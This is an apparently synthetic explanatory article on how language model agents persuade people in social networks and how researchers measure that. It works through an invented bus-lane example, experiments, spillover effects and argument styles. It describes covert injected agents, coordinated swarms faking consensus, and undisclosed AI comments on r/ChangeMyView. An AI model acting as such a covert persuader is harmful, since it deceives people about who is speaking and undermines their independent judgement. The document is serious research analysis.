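# Persuasion by language model agents in social networks

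## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with more text. ChatGPT runs on one. A *language model agent* is a program that uses such a model without a person typing each instruction. It reads messages, keeps some memory of earlier ones and decides what to post or reply. Agents can hold accounts on social media, and other users may be unable to tell those accounts from anyone else's. Political scientists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists all ask whether agents can change what people there think, but they do not always mean the same thing by the question.

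Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether agents can write effective arguments that someone could inject into online discussion "to steer the public opinion". They thought a persuasive model might rouse an informed public to useful action, or might spread misinformation and feed conflict. In their experiment, one agent argued with another about climate change, and people then judged the arguments. The experiment could hardly address more than a small part of the question, because a written argument is only the first step in the chain of events that leads to a change in public opinion.

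### One post, five links

The chain runs as follows:

1. An agent writes an argument.
2. Someone sees it.
3. That person's *stance*, their position on the statement at issue, moves.
4. The movement reaches other people.
5. The opinion of the population changes.

In a fictional town of 20,000 adults, the council wants to replace forty parking spaces on the high street with a bus lane. (All numbers about the town, here and below, are also invented.) Someone who wants the lane opens an account under the name Dana Reed and has an agent run it. The agent is an *injected agent*, one that an outside party places in a network to shift opinion there. It posts in the town's online group that buses lose eleven minutes on the high street at rush hour, that a lane would save most of that time, and that delivery vans could still use the road behind the shops.

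So far the model has only written a post, and even that can go wrong, since a model can write a fluent paragraph about the wrong street. Suppose the post is good. The group has 4,000 members, the platform's ranking software puts the post in 300 feeds, and 120 people read it. If it had gone up at three in the morning, six people might have read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build their account around this gap between posting a message and having it read. They borrow the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter must receive a message before she can accept it, and they object that almost all research on political persuasion by language models had looked only at acceptance. A volunteer in a survey experiment reads the text because the researcher has put it in front of her, whereas campaigns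 spend a great deal of money getting voters to read their messages.

Some of the 120 readers already wanted the bus lane. Others own shops on the high street and won't change their minds. A few had no firm view and become a little more favourable, so the average stance among readers rises slightly. This is the third link, but it doesn't establish the fourth, because a woman who has changed her mind about a bus lane may never mention it to anyone.

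The fourth link can also hold when the third fails. A reader whom the post only annoys may complain about it to his brother, who thinks the lane sounds sensible. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) reserve the word *contagion* for influence that passes through a change in the first person's own outcome. They point out that a message can also reach a second person by routes that don't depend on that change.

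Even if the argument spreads, the town as a whole may end up where it began. The shopkeepers may answer with a better post. The shift in opinion may fade before the council votes. Or only people who were already mildly in favour may become strongly in favour, which raises average support but leaves the numbers for and against unchanged.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) divides the chain differently, into four stages of a propaganda campaign: developers construct a model, the operator gains access to it, the operator disseminates the text, and an audience forms beliefs. It starts further back because its purpose is to find places where a developer, a platform or a government could interrupt a campaign. It has no separate stage for what readers pass on to people who never saw the text, though that stage is hard to leave out when the question is about steering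 a whole public.

### Networks, stances and effects

Researchers usually represent a social network as a graph, with a node for each person or account and links between those who interact. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) writes $A_{ij}=1$ when persons $i$ and $j$ have a link. A link may also carry a weight, which *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) says can naturally be read as the probability that the two people interact or as the influence that one has over the other.

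On top of the network of links, a social media platform has a *feed*, the selection of posts that a user sees on opening the site. The feed determines which linked accounts a user actually hears from on a given day, and it may include posts from accounts with which the user has no link. An agent injected into the network is one more node. Its operator can choose whom it follows but has to attract most of its followers.

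The stance of person $i$ at time $t$ is a number $x_i(t)$ between 0, flatly against the bus lane, and 1, wholly in favour. Some studies record only whether each person is for or against, so they miss a sizeable change such as a move from 0.30 to 0.45. *Opinion dynamics* is the study of how the whole list of stances changes from $X(0)$ at the start to $X(T)$ at the end as people influence one another.

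Two quantities separate the third link from the fourth. The *direct effect* is the change in people who saw the agent's own messages. The *spillover effect* is the change in people who did not see them but have a link to someone who did. (If the annoyed reader shows his brother a screenshot, the brother has seen the message and counts among the readers. If he merely grumbles, any change in the brother is spillover.) Let $Y(z,g)$ be the stance a person would have, where $z$ is 1 if she reads the post and 0 if not, and $g$ is 1 if one of her friends reads it and 0 if none does. *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference* (2023) then defines

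$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)], \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)],$$

with $\tau$ for the direct effect, $\delta$ for the spillover effect and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over people. For a group made up of one reader and $n$ friends who did not read, the average change is $(\tau+n\delta)/(n+1)$.

If the post moves its readers by $\tau=0.05$, and each reader has five friends who never saw it and who move by $\delta=0.01$, the average change in such a group of six is $(0.05+5\times 0.01)/6$, or about 0.017. If no friend belongs to two groups and the influence goes no further, the 120 readers contribute $120\times 0.05=6$ units of movement and their 600 friends contribute another 6. Averaged over the town's 20,000 adults, those 12 units raise the average stance by 0.0006. On a scale of 0 to 100, the post shifts its readers by five points and the town by 0.06 points. Although the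 effect on each friend is only a fifth of the effect on each reader, spillover accounts for half of the total movement, and a study that measured only readers would miss that half.

Such figures need not scale in proportion to the number of readers. Statisticians use "spillover" more broadly, for any effect of treatments that other people received, as *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) does. This includes effects on people who read the post themselves. Hearing about the bus lane from four friends may add little for someone who has already read the argument, or it may be what convinces her. Aronow and colleagues illustrate the general point with an experiment in Kenya that gave cash to half the households in each chosen village. We can learn from such a design about villages at half coverage, but perhaps not about what would happen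 if every household got the money. The effects can also depend on which households get it.

### Reasons, pressure and deception

Suppose now that the operator runs twelve accounts, and all twelve reply to the first post to agree. A reader who then starts to support the bus lane might do so because of the eleven minutes, because everybody in the group seems to want it, or because she trusts Dana Reed, who says she takes the number 14 with two small children every morning. These are different kinds of influence, though they look the same from outside.

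El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call a model's output rationally persuasive when it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call output manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They treat deception, which plants false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

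Pressure does not fit easily into that scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes some accounts that treat manipulation as trickery and others that treat it as pressure, meaning that the influencer penalizes refusal in a way that falls short of coercion. Pressure can occur without any false belief, as when teenagers press a friend to smoke and hide nothing from him, and deception can occur without pressure.

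An apparent majority can influence people in two ways, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). *Normative* influence leads people to conform with what others expect, while *informational* influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. People under normative influence may say things they do not believe, so their public comments may not be a reliable record of their stances.

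Deutsch and Gerard adapted Solomon Asch's experiment, in which a participant matches the length of a line after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer aloud. In one version, they replaced the confederates with lamps on a panel. Each participant sat behind a partition and saw lamps that appeared to show how three other participants had answered, but one accomplice worked the switches. This is a small-scale example of *apparent consensus*, the impression that many independent people agree when one operator controls all the answers.

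It is reasonable to treat other people's agreement as evidence when they reached their views independently. If twelve neighbours had each timed the bus and got eleven minutes, the reader would have good reason to believe the figure. But she does not know that the twelve neighbours are really language model agents. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes independence central to its concerns for this reason. It defines a swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying tone and content, adapt to replies as they come in, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat the same message, which helped observers spot them. Twelve agents with different writing habits and different stated reasons would look much more like twelve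 people.

Deception about who is speaking is also separate from deception about the subject. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* uses a scheme common among disinformation researchers that assesses actors, behaviour and content separately, because any of them may be authentic while the others are not. Every figure in the bus-lane post could be correct even though Dana Reed does not exist. How much this damages the argument depends on how far it relies on her word. Anyone with a watch can check the eleven minutes, but the story about the two children loses its value as evidence because it relied entirely on her credibility.

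### What experiments, models and simulations can show

In an experiment on people, researchers randomly assign some participants to read the agent's argument and compare their stances with those of the rest. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the argument. This method gives the most direct evidence on the third link. It establishes the effect only for those participants, that text and that topic, and researchers usually assume the second link without testing it.

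The fourth link needs a cleverer design, such as one by David Nickerson that Aronow and colleagues describe. Nickerson studied households with two registered voters. Canvassers urged some households to vote and others to recycle, and did not visit the rest. Since they spoke only to whoever opened the door, Nickerson could compare the housemates who had not come to the door in the two visited groups and see whether the appeal to vote had spread to them. He needed the recycling group because people who answer the door differ from people who do not. The same logic applies online, but influence there is not confined to a household. A researcher who assumes that only a reader's friends can be affected, when friends of friends are affected too, may get both the direct and the spillover effect wrong.

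Mathematical models address the later links by starting from an assumed rule for how a person's stance responds to the stances of neighbours (in one large family of models, by averaging them). The modeller then works out what the rule implies for the whole network. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) separates microscopic models, which follow each individual, from macroscopic ones, which follow only the distribution of opinions in a very large group. Both kinds can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is useful when intuition about networks is poor, but neither can show that people obey the rule.

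A good match with reality does not show that a model has found the real cause. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note that models in which large patterns emerge from individual behaviour give sufficient explanations but not necessary ones, since several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which produces divided neighbourhoods from residents' preferences alone, although discriminatory lending and other institutional causes could have produced the same map.

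A *simulated population* replaces the rule with language models. The researcher tells each of many agents to act as a member of a network and lets them talk to each other. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), each agent begins with one of five positions, from complete opposition to strong belief. At every posting step, the program reminds the agent of its starting position, shows it a sample of its neighbours' posts, and has it write a short private justification and then a public post. Researchers can rerun the simulation a hundred times with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a real town.

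Whether a simulation reveals anything about a real town depends on whether agents persuade one another as people do, the other question Breum and colleagues raised in 2023. Larooij and Törnberg are sceptical. They found many studies whose only check was that somebody judged the agents' behaviour believable, which does not show that the output is accurate enough for its purpose. They add that the event under study may appear in a model's training text, so a simulation can repeat what happened while appearing to predict it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that agents also tend to drift toward an "average persona" and vary less than people do. This could be a serious weakness in studies of persuasion. If the fate of the bus lane depends on thirty furious shopkeepers, a population of moderate and agreeable agents will leave out the people who matter most. *LLM-Based Social Simulations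 Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state which claims their simulations can support.

Simulated populations provide direct evidence only about agents themselves. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has one agent try to change other agents' beliefs, tracks how far its influence spreads, and treats the result as a finding about systems of agents. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that agents already run accounts on real platforms such as X, so some of the readers an injected agent reaches may also be agents. Applying such a finding to human readers requires separate evidence that people respond in the same way to the same kind of message.

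## How a shift of opinion is measured

To measure how Dana Reed's post about the bus lane affected the 120 people who read it, a researcher needs to know what their stances would have been if they had never seen it. Nobody can observe that, so a randomised experiment estimates it from other people, who are randomly assigned not to see the post. The readers' stances after reading are not much help on their own, because people who like buses are more likely to open a post about buses. Asking the readers both before and after is better, but the council may have published a new plan in between, and people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

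### The experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three studies about political opinions, participants first rated their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their stance. A web application then randomly assigned them, as they arrived, to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They exchanged text messages with their partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and then answered the same three questions again.

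Control participants also chatted with a model, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This chat served as a placebo, because if the controls had simply waited, a difference between the groups might have come from chatting with a machine. But only the treatment group spent the time thinking about the policy, and some of them may have changed their minds largely through their own thinking rather than the model's argument.

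The persuasive effect is the treated group's mean stance afterwards minus the control group's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. If both groups start at a mean of 49, and the treated group ends at 54 and the control group at 50, the effect is four points. The treated group rose by five points, but the control group rose by one without any persuasion.

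Random assignment makes the groups alike on average only if people stay to the end. If irritated participants leave the persuasive conversation, those who remain will look easier to persuade than people in general. In the three opinion studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, between 4% and 5% of participants left after meeting their partner and before giving a final stance, and in two studies the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds. This method takes the group that kept a larger share of its members and discards its highest answers until the shares match, then repeats the calculation, discarding the lowest answers instead. The AI's advantage over humans remained in both calculations.

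The last step is to ask participants again later. In September 2026 the same researchers invited everybody back, and 2,782 people from the opinion studies answered. Across their conversations, the effect of the AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. An earlier follow-up by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Follow-ups also help rule out the possibility that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that follow-ups are rare, so most published effects describe opinion a few minutes after the message, even though a council vote, for example, may be six weeks away.

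### How many people it takes

Suppose the bus-lane experiment has 500 people in each arm, with means of 54 and 50 and a standard deviation of 25 in both. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. The effect is 4 points, or $4/25=0.16$ standard deviations. Researchers use the second figure to compare studies with different scales, but it also depends on how much opinions vary within the group. In a town where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 4 points would be 0.4 standard deviations.

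Another 1,000 people would have given slightly different means. The standard error says how much such a difference tends to vary by chance:

$$SE = 25\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}} \approx 1.58$$

The 95% confidence interval is $4 \pm 1.96\times 1.58$, or about 0.9 to 7.1. It excludes zero, so the post probably shifted opinion, but the shift could be small or large.

*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. For an effect of $d$ standard deviations, the usual 5% test has 80% power when each arm contains about

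$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For $d=0.16$ that is about 610, so the experiment with 500 per arm was a little small and would miss a true four-point effect more than one time in four. Because $d$ enters as a square, small effects are very expensive. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, three quarters of a point, needs about 17,400 people per arm. Somebody who studies networks has to care about effects of this size: the friends in the fictional town, who never saw the post, moved by only one point in a hundred.

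Measuring people's stance before the message reduces the sample a study needs, because most of the variation in their final answers comes from where they began. If the earlier stance correlates at 0.8 with the later one, it accounts for $0.8^2=64\%$ of the variance, and an analysis that adjusts for it needs only 36% as many people for the same precision.

| Effect in standard deviations | Points on the scale | People per arm | People per arm after adjustment |
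|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4 | 610 | 220 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 17,400 | 6,300 |

With the original 500 people per arm, the same adjustment would narrow the interval to about 2.1 to 5.9, but it would require a few extra questions.

Small studies can also exaggerate effects. Without the adjustment, an estimate from 500 people per arm must exceed 3.1 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.75 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least four times the true effect, and journals may well prefer to publish significant results.

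Even a precise average shift of four points could mean either that every reader moved by four points or that one in ten moved by forty and the rest didn't move. The difference would matter a good deal in a close vote. The average also covers only people who received the message, and Chen and colleagues treat receiving a message as a separate step from accepting it.

### Rated convincing and actually persuasive

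It is much cheaper to ask people which argument they find more convincing. Breum and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of machine-written arguments about climate change, each in a different style, and ten workers chose the better one in each pair. To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every style a positive strength $p$ and assumes that

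$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. If three styles have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the strongest should beat the middle one two times in three and the weakest four times in five.

The probabilities depend only on the ratios between the strengths. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities, so no point on the scale means "persuades nobody", and one style will rank first even if none of them would change anyone's mind. Breum and colleagues did not measure the raters' own opinions, and a rater who already accepts climate science can pick the better argument without changing her mind. They also used only arguments that had already persuaded a simulated sceptic, and then kept only the pairs on which at least 80% of raters agreed.

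Ratings would still be useful if the messages people rate highly were also the ones that change their opinions. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between rated effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. But a correlation across people doesn't show which of two posts a campaign should use.

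Suppose three people read post A, rate it 60, 70 and 80, and shift their opinions by 1, 3 and 5 points. Three others read post B, rate it 50, 60 and 70, and shift by 3, 5 and 7 points. Across all six readers, ratings and shifts correlate at 0.45, because among readers of the same post, those who rated it higher shifted more. Yet post A has the higher average rating, while post B produced the larger average shift, five points against three, so choosing the post with the higher rating would mean choosing the less persuasive one.

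Researchers still disagree about how well ratings of persuasiveness predict actual persuasion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* defends ratings by citing a study by Ma and colleagues, in which anti-vaping advertisements that people initially rated more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. That is decent evidence for health advertisements, but it is less clear that it carries over to politics, where even professionals have trouble spotting a persuasive message. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a test of 172 campaign messages in which people who work in politics predicted the effects no better than the public did. A ranking like the one by Breum and colleagues is probably best read as a record of what people admire in an argument.

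### Deltas, actions and the answers of models

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. A poster whose view changes gives the successful comment a *delta*. Some researchers count deltas to measure persuasion by people and, more recently, by covert agents. A delta has one advantage over a rating, which is that the poster herself reports a change of view in a discussion she chose to start. But *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) describes the posters as "self-declared open-minded people", and counting their deltas leaves out people who only read the forum or would never post there. Deltas are also public, so some posters may give them out of politeness.

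Deltas also depend on timing. The 2017 paper cites earlier findings that early commenters succeed more often and that the chance of success falls almost to zero after four exchanges. An agent that answers within seconds could therefore collect more deltas than a person who makes the same argument hours later.

Actions are harder to fake than stated opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions and counted only those who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and pressed the button. They also measured donations. These actions take little effort, and the participants were paid to take part in the study, so signing a petition does not show that a person would also change her vote.

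They also found that the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on actions. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in a second study, the correlation was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero. By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found, in comparisons from 317 studies, that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because 15 data points are too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.5, and eight leave an even wider range possible.

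Measures of attitudes and signatures can give different results because the two can change in different people. In the petition studies, attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who has wanted a bus lane for years can sign a petition for it without any change in attitude. A study has to measure both attitudes and signatures to detect this supporter as well as an opponent who has softened without signing.

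The cheapest measure uses no human participants. At the end of each simulated dialogue, Breum and colleagues prompted the sceptical agent to say whether it was now convinced, beginning its answer with yes or no. They ran each set-up 100 times and took the share of yeses as the probability of persuasion. Other simulations use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. These methods measure a model's output when it plays a role, which in at least some cases is a poor predictor of how people respond. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would considerably improve people's environmental habits, but the behaviour of real participants did not change significantly.

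### When the control group hears about it

In the experiment described so far, each participant sat alone with a screen. Inside the town's online group, the same experiment is subject to *interference*, meaning that one person's outcome depends on what other people received. For example, a researcher might show Dana's post to a random half of the members and hide it from the other half, but the two halves talk to each other over the next week.

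In the town example, reading the post moves a person by five points, and having a friend who read it moves a non-reader by one. Everybody starts at 50 and has at least one friend who read the post. If readers gain nothing more when their friends repeat the argument, they end at 55 and non-readers end at 51, so the experiment measures an effect of four points, which is a fifth too low. If their friends' talk also moves readers by a point, the groups end at 56 and 51, and the measured effect of five is correct. The experiment misses the non-readers' one-point gain in both cases because it includes nobody unaffected by the post. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the same estimate.

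Researchers can separate a post's direct effect from its spillover effect by randomising whole groups. They take several hundred online groups with no links between them and choose half at random. In each chosen group, they show the post to one randomly selected member. In each of the other groups, they also select a member at random but show them nothing. The difference in average opinion between the two sets of selected members is the direct effect, and the difference between their friends is the spillover effect. Researchers could also show the post to a larger share of some groups to test whether the effects grow or fade as more people read it.

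This design needs a larger sample because members of one group resemble each other, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty strangers. If the researcher measures $m$ people per group and their stances correlate at $\rho$ within groups, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 friends per group and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Detecting the one-point spillover effect required about 3,500 people per arm after adjustment for the earlier stance. If 0.05 is the correlation left after that adjustment, it would now require about 6,900 people per arm, or some 340 groups. Few researchers can recruit the nearly 700 live groups needed for two arms.

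### Platforms for controlled experiments

Running an experiment with even a few dozen groups requires software that most social scientists can't write. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents a free platform on which researchers assemble experiments from ready-made stages, for example a survey, a live group chat and a second survey. Agents, each with instructions and a persona, can join the chat alongside people, and the software can slow the agents' messages so that they don't appear at machine speed. In a year of public access, 88 experimenters used the platform with 9,195 participants.

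Participants on Deliberate Lab belong to *cohorts*, which share a chat and can run in parallel, so the cohort is a natural unit for group randomisation. Researchers can also move people between cohorts during an experiment. This is useful for matching people with opposite views before a discussion, but moving them afterwards would carry the agent's arguments into another group and reintroduce interference between groups. Dropouts do more damage here than in a survey, because one person who leaves can spoil the data of everyone in the chat. A cohort of recruited strangers is also very different from a town where people have known each other for years.

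A chat window also doesn't look much like a social media site. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the real site inside the participant's browser. Its Chrome extension loads a Reddit page in the older design and replaces the title, text, image, author, vote count and comments with whatever the researcher has written, leaving the rest of the page unchanged. When the participant votes or comments, the page responds as usual, but the extension sends the action to the researcher's database and nothing reaches Reddit. This keeps the study off the live site, unlike an unauthorised experiment cited by Mao and colleagues, in which researchers posted undisclosed AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. Participants in Outer Limits still believe that their votes count, so the researcher has to tell them the truth afterwards.

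In a test with 219 people, those who saw altered pages found them no stranger than others found the real ones, even when the researchers had warned them about possible alterations. The test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. Mao and colleagues chose this fairly generous margin after collecting the data. The test also used only two posts, both from a humour forum.

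Outer Limits can measure how a post affects its reader, but not how that reader then affects other people, because nothing leaves the browser. Mao and colleagues contrast it with experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, whose browser extension reorders the posts in a person's own feed. In those experiments, the friends are real and a comment reaches them, but the researcher can't choose the wording of the posts, and no two participants see the same ones. Neither tool is therefore enough to test Dana's exact post on a real network of friends.

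### Comparing the shift with a deliberative poll

A four-point shift in opinion is the same size whether what the model said was true or invented. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) also tries to measure one aspect of a shift's quality, by comparing it with the results of a *deliberative poll*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then ask for their views again. If a model moves people in roughly the same directions as this process does, its influence is at least not obviously suspect. The comparison doesn't require prior agreement on the right answer to any question.

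The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each gave their views on one topic, talked to one of six models and gave their views again. Three quarters discussed the topic with a model that had no instruction to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked about travel. The control was especially important because about half the topics concerned chatbots, and any conversation with a chatbot might change a person's view of chatbots.

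The average shifts across the proposals resembled those in the deliberative polls for the political questions ($p=0.02$) and the questions about chatbots ($p=0.01$). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, although participants rated some, particularly GPT-5, as clearly less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than others.

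Deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, while conversations with models left it about the same. Views also drew together in the polls but spread out slightly after the conversations, though the spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group ($p=0.07$). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear.

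Even when the direction matches, people may also have moved for different reasons. A model might use invented statistics to push users toward the view of a deliberative poll, and comparing averages would not reveal this. The benchmark can also penalize a model for giving people a relevant fact that the briefing papers left out, if that fact moves them the other way. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating each large divergence separately.

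## What makes a machine-written argument persuasive

Whoever runs Dana Reed's account has to decide how the agent should argue. The agent could open its post with the eleven minutes, sympathise with people who will lose a parking space, or scold the council for waiting so long. Breum and colleagues compared styles like these in 2023, in an early experiment on what makes machine-written arguments succeed.

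### Ten styles of argument about climate change

In one experiment, two agents, a convincer and a sceptic, both running on Llama-2-70B-chat, argued about climate change in five steps. The sceptic opened with a fixed line calling climate change a hoax. The convincer wrote one argument, and the sceptic replied. The convincer then asked, again in fixed words, whether the sceptic now believed that climate change is real and that humans cause it. The sceptic answered yes or no and gave reasons.

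The baseline instructions told the convincer only that it had one chance to convince a sceptic. In nine other conditions, the instructions also named a *social intent*, something a speaker conveys to a listener alongside the content of the argument. The intents were knowledge, trust, support, status, similarity, identity, power, fun and conflict. For trust, the convincer had to stress honesty and a willingness to rely on the sceptic's judgement. For status it had to show admiration, and for conflict it had to sound angry. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which holds that the force of an argument depends partly on such intents.

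The sceptic came in three versions. The soft one was not entirely sure that climate change is real, the moderate one was a plain sceptic, and the hard one was very sceptical and described in its instructions as difficult to convince. The experiment produced 100 dialogues for each combination of style and sceptic, or 3,000 in all.

Against the moderate sceptic, only the trust and support styles succeeded more than half the time. Status succeeded in about 40% of dialogues, and knowledge came fourth. Identity and conflict did worse than the baseline. Average success fell by 48% from the soft sceptic to the moderate one and by another 73% from the moderate to the hard one. At those rates, a style that persuaded 80% of soft sceptics would persuade about 42% of moderate ones and 11% of hard ones. This is only weak evidence that agents respond to arguments as people do, because the researchers wrote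 the stubbornness into the instructions.

Human raters ranked the styles differently. In 2,016 judgements of paired arguments, they put knowledge well ahead of the other social intents, followed by status, trust and support. The experiment can't establish that models are persuaded by warmth and people by facts.

Such ratings don't show whether anyone changed their stance, and the raters saw only arguments that had convinced the sceptic. Arguments based on knowledge did this less often than those based on trust, so the knowledge arguments that raters saw may have been unusually strong. Every argument was also about climate change, where a writer can use many more established facts than in a debate about whether a town should put up a statue.

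The knowledge arguments hardly differed from the baseline ones. Breum and colleagues represented each argument as a vector of numbers capturing its social intents, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity to the baseline was 0.95 for knowledge and between 0.60 and 0.77 for the other styles. Llama apparently argued from information whether or not the prompt told it to. The raters may therefore have preferred the model's ordinary style to versions in which it also had to flatter, joke or sound angry. Length may also have made some arguments more persuasive, since the styles that worked best on the sceptic produced longer texts.

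### Machine replies on r/ChangeMyView

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, studied which social intents models express without being asked to. They took 13,504 posts on social and political subjects from r/ChangeMyView, all from before 2016, too early for a language model to have written them. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo each replied to every post after being told they had one chance to change the poster's view. Classifiers then scored the machine replies and the original human comments for the nine intents. The human comments included 7,254 that had helped earn a delta.

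Among the human comments, the odds of conveying knowledge were 84% higher in delta comments than in other comments, and the odds of conveying similarity were 58% higher. Odds are the probability $p$ that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, $p/(1-p)$. For example, if 20% of other comments conveyed knowledge, their odds would be 0.25. Odds 84% higher would be 0.46, meaning that about 32% of delta comments conveyed knowledge.

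Nearly all of the machine replies expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title, whereas trust was the second rarest intent in delta comments. The machine replies also had about 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than delta comments, and about 39% lower odds of conveying similarity.

Dönmez and Falenska showed human raters 100 posts, each with a reply by GPT-3.5 and a "delta" comment, a human comment that had changed the poster's view. In 83 cases, at least two of the three raters thought the GPT-3.5 reply was more likely to change the poster's view. But the raters were guessing how the posters would react, and no poster had seen the GPT-3.5 reply.

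GPT-3.5 may have written better arguments, but the raters may also have rewarded text that was easy to agree with. Most raters agreed with the machine reply in 92 cases and with the human comment in 66. In the 42 cases where most raters agreed with only one text, they chose that text 37 times. Whether the texts relied on trust or on knowledge made little difference to the raters' preference.

Language models don't always argue warmly either. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 relied on logic and facts, while the human debaters expressed more trust and support and told more stories. The researchers had limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at a time and told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which left little room for sympathy. Warmth also doesn't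 reliably affect what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which changing the agent's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

### The number of factual claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, provides much stronger evidence about the effect of facts because it measured people's own stances. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, and most of those in the treatment groups talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw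 out the person's views before arguing (*deep canvassing*).

The information instruction worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both have support in earlier research.

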